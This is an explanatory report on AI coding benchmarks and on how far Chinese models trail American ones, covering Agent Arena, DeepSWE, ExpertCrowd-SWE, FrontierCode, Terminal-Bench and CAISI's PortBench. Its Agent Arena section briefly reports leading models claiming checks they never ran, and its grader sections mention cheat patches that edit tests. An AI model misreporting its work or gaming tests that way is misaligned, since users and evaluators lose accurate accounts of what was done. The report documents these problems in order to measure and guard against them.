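Arena, a company, ranks AI models against one another by how people respond to them. Chinese models have ranked higher for some kinds of work than for others. In July, developers in Arena's blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website or app that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Someone comparing two web pages can quickly judge which looks and works better, but not which has code that will be easier to change later.

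Agent Arena, a newer ranking, covers longer jobs. On November 5, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 user sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, roughly "Moonshot AI opens the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which tops Agent Arena's open-source ranking"). Two weeks earlier, Moonshot AI had reported that the model came a close second on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

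The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because Moonshot AI's launch table included only three American models. At least nine of the 12 entries above K3.1 Pro on Agent Arena were therefore either models missing from that table or those three models run with different settings.

Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, so no model should get easier users or jobs on average. It measures five signals and reports how far each model is above or below the average model. The headline score is the average of the five, and K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%.

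| Signal | What Arena measures | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task is "approve" or "disapprove" | +3.9% |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | +7.7% |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the model's fix after correcting it | +6.5% |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the model needs to recover from a failed one | +7.9% |
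| Tool hallucination | Whether the model calls a tool that doesn't exist | About −0.5% (calculated) |

K3.1 Pro's biggest reported improvement over K3 was in recovering from failed commands, a skill close to what Terminal-Bench tests. K3 had scored −4.5% on that signal. K3.1 Pro ranked only fourth among open-weight models on confirmed success, the signal closest to measuring whether the job got done. None of the five signals measures how much time the user saved.

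Users can also approve work that is wrong. Arena examined 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models for a separate index of AI behaviour and found that even leading models sometimes reported checks they had never run. A user who believes such a report may well click "approve", so a model that confidently reports false success could rank above one that reports a problem.

Many users may click nothing. The standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points if all 17,500 sessions had produced a yes-or-no verdict, and about 1.2 if only one in ten did. A bigger worry is that users who don't respond may differ from those who do. Someone who gives up in frustration may close the page, and random assignment can't recover the missing verdict.

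Two of the signals, steerability and bash recovery, count only sessions in which something has already gone wrong. If a model rarely needs correcting, its steerability score is based mostly on the unusual cases in which it does, and those are probably harder. Bash recovery has the same weakness, and its count also stops at the next command that runs without an error, even if that command did nothing useful.

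Most tasks on Agent Arena aren't programming. Of the 160,480 tasks in one week, 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% debugging it, and the rest included research, planning and documents. K3.1 Pro also led the open-weight models in the site's separate coding category. The mix of tasks keeps changing as the site adds features. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect their GitHub repositories only since August 26, and their email and calendars since October 27.

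Each score is relative to the average model, so a model's score can also fall when the model hasn't changed. K3 scored +9.75% when it overtook GLM-5.2, according to the online summary *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*. By November, its score was +0.9%, probably because the addition of stronger models had raised the average. Arena changed its signals and their definitions again on November 18, so K3.1 Pro's +5.1% isn't directly comparable with later scores either.

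## Which newer benchmarks repair the faults, and what do they cost?

Each newer coding benchmark repairs some of SWE-bench's faults, but none repairs them all, and the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within a point of the best American models on DeepSWE but 35 points behind the leader on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Most of these benchmarks have far fewer tasks than SWE-bench, and several keep the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them.

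### Fresh tasks: SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both from 2025, use software to keep collecting recent issues and their fixes from public projects. Evaluators test a model on tasks newer than its training data, so it can't have memorised the fixes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "continuous collection".

Automation makes such tasks easy to produce, but it doesn't fix SWE-bench's other faults. The hidden tests still come from the original pull request, so they can require a function name that isn't in the issue. The fix is also already online when anyone runs the benchmark, so a model with internet access could look it up.

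The set of tasks keeps changing too, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. If a benchmark gains 50 tasks a month and a model can solve about half of them, its scores on two different months' tasks could easily differ by 10 points by chance. To compare a March model with an October one, an evaluator has to run both on the same tasks, all newer than either model's training data. If the October model's training data ended two months ago, only 100 tasks qualify.

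### Tasks written for the benchmark: DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE

Benchmarks can also avoid memorised fixes by using new tasks that no project has ever solved. Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, wrote 113 such tasks for DeepSWE, covering 91 active projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that a hand-written program grades each task by what the code does, so a model can choose its own design and function names. Every model runs in the mini-SWE-agent harness without internet access and makes four attempts at each task. Running out of time counts as a failure.

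Datacurve has since revised the benchmark to remove unreliable tests and grade each model's code in a clean copy of the environment (*DeepSWE v1.1*, aesincs, 2026). The models' ranking hardly changed.

The tasks are now public on Harbor, a site for running such benchmarks. A model trained after their release may have seen them, which weakens the protection against memorisation.

The top scores have also stopped rising. Claude Fable 5 scored 70% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% in September. In early October, Vrdoljak and colleagues found four models between 71.4% and 72.3%. Faulty tasks may be holding the scores down. The *TestJack* audit found underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks, and a model that solved only the other 84 would score 74.3%, close to the top score. The match could be a coincidence, because models passed many of SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks. Stanford AIMS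 Lab's *DeepSWE* page has task-by-task results for 68 test subjects, so a researcher could check whether the leading models fail those 29 tasks more often than the other 84.

ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers. Its engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to code they knew well, mostly in public projects. The median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, while SWE-bench Pro's gold patches average 107. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe how an engineer builds a task:

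1. The engineer drafts a request for a fixed version of a project, with a plan for grading it. The rules forbid using a bug that somebody has already fixed in public.
2. Once a reviewer approves the draft, the engineer writes a reference solution and a grading program. AI tools may help to set up the environment, but the idea and the solution must be the engineer's own.
3. The grading program has to give the reference solution full marks. It has to give zero to the untouched code and to a patch that only adds a comment.
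4. A senior engineer checks the task, its solution and its grader, along with trial runs by leading models.

For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, which guards against rejecting correct work. For 30 tasks, it had to reject a cheat, such as a patch that edits the tests. Tasks without one of these checks are less protected against the error it is meant to catch.

A patch can earn part of the marks. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are *blockers* that the patch must meet. Fourteen tasks also have *gates*, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. The grader works out the score as follows:

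```
total = sum of the weights of the criteria the patch meets

any gate fails:                score = 0
gates pass, a blocker fails:   score = total or the task's cap, whichever is lower
otherwise:                     score = total
```

On a hypothetical task with ten equal criteria, one of which is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, a patch scores 0.90 if it misses one ordinary criterion and 0.60 if it misses only the blocker. If the task has a gate against editing the project's tests, a patch that edits them scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

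Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (33.5%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (32.5%) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (32.2%) were effectively tied for last place among the seven models. Opus 5.5 earned full marks for a complete patch on 26.6% of its attempts, DeepSeek's model on 3.0%, and Qwen on 1.0%.

Some of the gap may come from the harness. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models each had tools specific to their developer, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok shared one general-purpose set, and those three finished last. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that differences in tools could affect the scores and plan to rerun every model with the same tool.

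How Toptal treated unfinished attempts also matters for first place. It discarded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, almost exactly level with GPT-6 Astra. Grading them as they stood would probably have lowered its score less, because an unfinished patch can earn some marks.

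### Private company code: Real-SWE

Nearly all the projects in DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE are public, so models have probably trained on the surrounding code even if they have never seen the solutions. Specific Labs licensed private code from companies instead. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes codebases including those of a consumer finance service and an events app with over 200,000 users.

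One task concerns a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still send the invoice. The model must find out how the existing code represents all this, and it can call simulated versions of the tax service and the company's ledger.

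Specific Labs ran each model eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra (33.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (31.2%). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was fourth with 28.8%. Kimi K3 scored 18.8%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.2%.

These scores come from only ten tasks, so a single task that Fable 5.1 always solves and GLM-5.3 never does would account for Fable 5.1's ten-point lead. We calculate that the 95% margin of error on Fable 5.1's score is between about 11 and 30 points either way, depending on how unevenly its successes were spread across the tasks.

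The harness differs too. Specific Labs wanted to test the products companies use, so Kimi K3 ran in Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. GLM-5.3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Longer and broader work: FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, while FrontierSWE tests much larger projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks in the September 2026 version, including rewriting the version-control program Git in another language and training a model to forecast the weather. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 20 hours per attempt. Each attempt is scored from 0% to 100%, and the main score is the average. All models use the same simple harness at their highest reasoning effort.

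The June version reported a "dominance" score instead, according to LLM Stats' *FrontierSWE* page. That score seems to depend on which other models a model is compared with, so GLM-5.2's 74.4 in June doesn't mean that it completed 74.4% of the work, and the score can't be compared with one from version 2. AnotherWrapper's *FrontierSWE v2* (2026), a price and score listing, shows a version 2 score of 57% for Claude Fable 5.1 as of September 1. It had scores for only two models, both from Anthropic.

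Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers a wider range of work. Its 66 command-line tasks include security, hardware and media as well as software, so a high score isn't purely a measure of software engineering. The maintainers removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixed 19 to make version 4.0. They give four reasons for the removals, each covering two tasks: every current model solved them every time, models refused them, their solutions had become public, or they had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

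The harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 revealed a much wider gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 than version 2.1 had shown. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) listed K3 at 88.3% on version 2.1, three points behind Fable 5.1. On version 4.0, K3 scored 21.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 34 points. Evaluators stopped using version 2.1 because the top models scored nearly the same. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page showed the top three between 86% and 88% on October 1.

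Moonshot AI then closed the gap within weeks. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). The lead is little more than one task out of 66, so this is a tie. But K3, the model K3.1 Pro is built on, had scored about 46 points lower in September.

The extra training probably explains much of that rise. The 66 tasks are also public, so prior exposure to them could have raised the score of K3.1 Pro or any of its rivals.

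### Grading more than behaviour: FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode, from the maker of the coding agent Devin, measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Lu and colleagues combine ordinary tests with several other checks, and each one deals with something that SWE-bench's hidden tests get wrong or ignore:

- **Different names and designs.** On some tasks, a language model adjusts the reference tests to fit the names and structure of the patch before running them. A correct solution to the Pylint task described earlier would then pass without a function called `get_annotation`. The risk is that the language model could adjust a test so far that a wrong patch passes.
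- **The model's own tests.** The grader runs the tests that the model wrote on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there can't be detecting the bug.
- **Unrelated changes.** The grader can limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- **Style and design.** An AI judge compares the patch with the maintainer's written standards.

A patch that fails any of the maintainer's blockers scores zero, and any other patch earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. This is stricter than ExpertCrowd-SWE, where a patch that fails a blocker can keep 60% of the marks. A score of 45% on one benchmark therefore can't be compared with 67% on the other.

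The task writers also tested their graders with deliberately bad solutions, to see whether any would pass, and with valid alternative solutions, to see whether any would be rejected. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but the figure is hard to use because it refers in one place to false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

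Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version on October 27. It adds more projects and new kinds of work, such as security fixes. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Every model in Cognition's comparison of the two versions scored lower on the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
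|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |

Cognition, an American company, made SWE-2 by further training the Chinese model Kimi K3, which raised its score on version 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0%. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The extra training may have suited the older tasks better than the new ones, but the larger tasks in version 2.0 also widened the gap between the top two models and the others. Cognition adds that open-weight models have a lot of room to improve, and that Western ones have even more.

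### Where the order changes

The table gives the leading results for each group on the benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks. Cognition published all the September 10 scores alongside those of its own model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Date (2026) | Leading Western models | Leading Chinese models | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE, first version (dominance score) | – | June | Claude Opus 4.8 75.1, GPT-5.5 72.6 | GLM-5.2 74.4 | Proximal |
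| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 57% | – | AnotherWrapper |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | September 10 | GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7% | Kimi K3 68.5% | Cognition |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | October 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both 71.4–72.3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 71.4–72.3% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 100 | September 10 | GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 50.9% | Kimi K3 44.2% | Cognition |
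| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% | SWE-2 (built on Kimi K3) 23.9% | Cognition |
| Real-SWE | 10 | September | Claude Fable 5.1 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% | GLM-5.3 28.8%, Kimi K3 18.8% | Specific Labs |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | October 1–10 | Claude Opus 5.5 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% | Qwen3.8-Max 33.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32.5% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
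| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | September 10 | GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% | Kimi K3 21.5% | Cognition |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Late November | Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |

In the September results, Kimi K3 scored one point higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, but Fable 5.1 led by 7 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 20 on Real-SWE and 34 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Quoting only one of these results could make the models look nearly equal or far apart.

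GLM-5.2 had equally mixed results in June. It beat GPT-5.5 by 1.8 points on FrontierSWE, but Z.ai reported a score of 46.2% for it on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 had 67% on the official leaderboard of June 20, which theanonymousone (2026) shared in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. The DeepSWE gap is better evidence about the two models because about 21 points on 113 tasks is too large for luck, while the FrontierSWE lead is small and depends on a relative score. FrontierSWE also gives credit for partial progress on very long projects, and GLM-5.2 may be better at those than at finishing a precisely defined change.

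In the autumn results, Chinese models were level with the leaders on two benchmarks whose tasks are public, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. They were further behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE and Real-SWE, whose tasks are mostly or wholly private. Training on public tasks could produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't specific to Chinese models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was also within a point of the DeepSWE leaders and 27 points behind the leader on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in their tasks and grading, and the companies that run them tested the models before Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro.

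Averages also hide large differences between models on individual tasks. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, about cancelled jobs in a program called Asynq, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Even the two leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks.

### What the repairs cost

**Good tasks take a lot of expert time.** The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's original 150 tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, over 6,000 hours in total. Scale AI's engineers needed 404 hours to repair SWE-bench Pro. At Toptal, 39 engineers helped write tasks, but only 17 have a task in the final 100.

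The tests are also expensive to run. On the June DeepSWE leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $7.23. If those figures are for single attempts, a full run with four attempts at every task costs about $9,800 for Fable 5 and $3,300 for GPT-5.5. FrontierSWE could take up to 3,400 hours of running time per model (34 tasks × 5 attempts × 20 hours), although an evaluator can run many attempts at once.

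**These costs keep the benchmarks small, which makes the scores less certain.** Published error bars often understate the uncertainty. Fable 5 scored 70% on DeepSWE with a margin of 4 points, but that covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. A margin that allowed for a different set of 113 tasks could be up to about 8 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues measured both sources of uncertainty for ExpertCrowd-SWE and found that the choice of tasks added two to ten times as much as rerunning the models.

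**Outsiders can't check private tasks.** OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. Toptal has released only 24 of its 100 tasks. Even if those 24 were a random sample and an auditor found no faults in them, up to about 12% of all the tasks could still be faulty.

FrontierCode's tasks remain private, but Cognition lets other organisations run them. Artificial Analysis runs all 132 tasks in version 2.0 in its own harness, with three attempts at each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. These runs are a check on Cognition's scores, but Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's grading program, so any fault in the criteria would affect both sets of results. It also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge, which could affect the scores of GPT models.

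Private tasks aren't completely secret either. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the request and the code to the developer's servers. Whether the developer could later train on them depends on its contract with the evaluator. An evaluator can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own machines, so the task never has to leave them.

**Public tasks quickly become less useful as tests** because their solutions spread and developers learn what kind of work the tasks involve. Terminal-Bench's early results for version 3.0 included 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by late November the best score on version 4.0 was 67.2%. Private benchmarks need replacing too. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page labels Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 "Legacy". Each replacement restores some room for higher scores, but the new scores can't be compared directly with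 older ones. Artificial Analysis already lists a Terminal-Bench 4.1, with the same 66 tasks and updated grading programs. If the new grading changed K3.1 Pro's result on one task, its two-point lead could shrink by up to 1.5 points.

**Some of these benchmarks come from companies that sell related products or services.** Datacurve sells coding data, Toptal hires out engineers, and Cognition sells a coding agent. A benchmark that leading models fail is good advertising for a company that can supply more hard tasks. Toptal selected its final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, so its scores are a poor guide to how often those models succeed at ordinary work.

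Cognition's position is the most awkward, since it scores its own model on its own benchmark. It used the 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 to promote SWE-2 in September, then published the much lower score on version 2.0 in October. The second result makes deliberate favouritism look less likely, but customers can't inspect the tasks behind either score. Terminal-Bench's safeguards are its open tasks and its mix of competing American and Chinese funders. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX AI and Z.ai provide the grants for its leaderboard runs.

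## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do estimates run from two months to ten?

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and ten months behind the best American ones. The shortest estimate relies on results that a Chinese lab chose and reported itself, while the longest relies on tests with private tasks. Most independent estimates from the first half of the year fall between four and eight months. By one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December. All these figures describe general ability, including maths and science, and the lag in programming alone is less certain.

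### PortBench, the US government's private coding test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs Chinese and American models in the same harness. It has also built PortBench, a coding test whose tasks it keeps private. In each task, the model gets a working command-line tool, a program people use by typing commands, and must rewrite it in a different programming language. Hidden tests then check the new version.

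As a made-up example, a model might have to rewrite in Rust a small Python program that counts the words in a file. The tests could run the new program on an empty file, a file in Chinese and a file that doesn't exist, and check that it responds as the original does. The original program defines the correct behaviour in every case, so the model doesn't have to guess it. This avoids the vague issues and unguessable function names of SWE-bench, but it also makes the task less like an ordinary request from a colleague.

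CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1. The model solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, 7 points less than GPT-5.5 at 81%. The gap was 34 points on PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The July report on GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of about 12 points. On PortBench, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, a gap of 19 points.

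A gap in percentage points depends partly on how hard the test is, so these numbers alone don't prove that Chinese models do well on familiar tests and fall behind on new ones. Two models that both score near 90% can't be 30 points apart, however much their abilities differ. CAISI's own statistical model is one way around this problem.

### How CAISI turns task results into one ability score

CAISI borrows a method from school testing called *item response theory*. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

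```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

ability equal to difficulty:   50%
ability 1 above difficulty:    73%
ability 2 above difficulty:    88%
```

CAISI estimates these abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large grid of results (35 models on 16 benchmarks in the May evaluation). A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. The method can also handle missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of one security benchmark and used the method to estimate the rest.

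CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing a Chinese model's ability score with those of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and the trend lines for the two countries were also roughly eight months apart.

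That figure is mostly not about code. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Software engineering therefore makes up a fifth of the score, and PortBench at most a tenth. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which fits DeepSeek V4 Pro badly. On six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results, including all those in maths and science, it was within 7 points of GPT-5.5. Most of the lag comes from the other three:

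| Benchmark | What it tests | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | No | 44% | 78% |

The widest gap is on a public benchmark, so secrecy alone can't explain where DeepSeek's model did badly. But DeepSeek's technical report featured none of the three tests.

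CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. CAISI had changed the tests, so this result doesn't show that China caught up by two months between April and June. The July set left out ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks.

### Do Chinese models fall further on code they haven't seen?

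The formula for ability suggests a fairer way to compare the gaps on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. If p is a model's chance of success, the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of p divided by 1 − p, and under CAISI's model they equal ability minus difficulty:

```
log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − δ
```

When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out. A fixed difference in ability therefore produces the same gap in log-odds on an easy task as on a hard one, even though the gap in percentage points changes. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, the calculation is:

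```
SWE-bench Verified
  Opus 4.8:  ln(0.871 / 0.129) =  1.91
  GLM-5.2:   ln(0.753 / 0.247) =  1.11     gap 0.80

PortBench
  Opus 4.8:  ln(0.607 / 0.393) =  0.43
  GLM-5.2:   ln(0.417 / 0.583) = −0.34     gap 0.77
```

GLM-5.2 was about as far behind Opus 4.8 on the private test as on the public one, but its gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 0.34 on the public test to 1.60 on the private test.

Both results are correct, and the choice of American rival decides which one a reader sees. It helps to look at how far each model falls between the two tests. The table combines the scores from CAISI's May and July reports, with the log-odds calculated from them:

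| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Log-odds, SWE-bench Verified | Log-odds, PortBench | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.45 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 1.32 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.03 | −0.25 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 0.99 | −0.36 | 1.36 |
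| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.11 | −0.34 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.91 | 0.43 | 1.48 |

GPT-5.5 is unusual because it did almost as well on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified, so its lead over every other model, including the American ones, is larger on PortBench. Opus 4.8's score dropped slightly more between the two benchmarks than GLM-5.2's did, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Opus 4.8 also scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than one point higher on PortBench. If a Chinese lab had released those two Opus models, people would probably have cited them as an example of training for the test.

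The two Chinese models do fall further on average, by 1.36 compared with 0.94 for the five American models. This is weak support for the claim, because there are only two Chinese models and the American models' falls range from 0.18 to 1.48.

Luck could also hide a real change in the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. CAISI gives standard errors of 4 to 4.5 points for the two models on PortBench, which imply a standard error of about 0.3 for the change in the gap. The true change could therefore be as large as 0.6 in either direction. GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 grew by more than four standard errors, which is too much to be luck.

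The conversion to log-odds is also rough because the formula is meant for tasks that either succeed or fail, while PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden tests that a port passes. Two models could both score 50%, one by porting half the tools perfectly and the other by writing ports that each fail half their tests. A customer would much prefer the first. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison in May because its method couldn't yet handle partial-credit scores.

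Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified matter too, because they narrow the gaps between strong models' scores. If 5% of the tasks were impossible to pass in CAISI's set-up, Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 on the remaining tasks would be 1.06 instead of 0.80. Its lead would then be smaller on the private test than on the public one.

The two tests differ in task as well as privacy. SWE-bench requires small repairs to large Python projects, while PortBench requires a complete program. GPT-5.5 may simply be very good at writing complete programs, in which case its PortBench score is weak evidence about whether other models memorised SWE-bench.

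### Three objections to CAISI's results

Much of the argument depends on PortBench, which is a narrow test. It is CAISI's only private coding benchmark, and outsiders know little about it. In May CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description, but the July report still has only a couple of sentences, which don't give the number of tools, the languages or the size of the programs. Later results on private tests from Toptal and Specific Labs also put Chinese models well behind the leader.

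A second objection concerns the harness and the token budget, two of the likely reasons for CAISI's generally low scores on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI runs every model in a basic harness called ReAct, in which the model thinks, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. The budget on SWE-bench Verified was 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task, which CAISI calculates as follows:

```
weighted tokens = output tokens
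                + 0.23 × different input tokens
                + 0.02 × all input tokens, repeats included
```

Suppose a model writes 150,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, its total input is 10 million tokens. The weighted count is 150,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 419,000, within the budget. A model that did the same work but thought twice as long before each step would need 569,000 and run out.

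Giving every model the same budget is fair in one sense, but it doesn't account for price. A customer who chooses a cheap Chinese model can spend some of the savings on letting it work longer. CAISI doesn't report how often each model used up its budget, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The third objection is that CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek describes CAISI as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI" and lists assessing "adversary AI systems" among its responsibilities. Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench includes tasks that suit American models.

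There is some evidence against deliberate bias by CAISI. It fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reported findings that favour DeepSeek, such as lower costs than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. A CAISI table from December 2025 also lists DeepSeek's older R1-0528 model at 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which is higher than the 33% Epoch AI measured but lower than the 57.6% DeepSeek reported.

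CAISI's presentation is less even-handed than its method. One chart in the May evaluation shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, where its model looks level with the American ones, next to benchmarks from CAISI's set where the model lags. CAISI picked the second group for the contrast. The eight-month figure doesn't have this problem because it uses the whole set.

### No PortBench score since GLM-5.2

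CAISI's most recent published coding results for a Chinese model are for GLM-5.2, and Chinese labs have released three flagships since. CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limited choice of tests to the way the model was hosted. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

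Moonshot AI's K3 beat GLM-5.2 in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, by 32% to 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, again for cybersecurity. CAISI doesn't seem to have published any evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that came closest to the American leaders in the autumn. A PortBench score for that model would be more useful than retesting the 2026 models that are already widely tested, because Moonshot AI gave it so much extra practice on automatically graded tasks.

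### How other analysts count the months

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the best models overall on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last day when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag between the two days averaged four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

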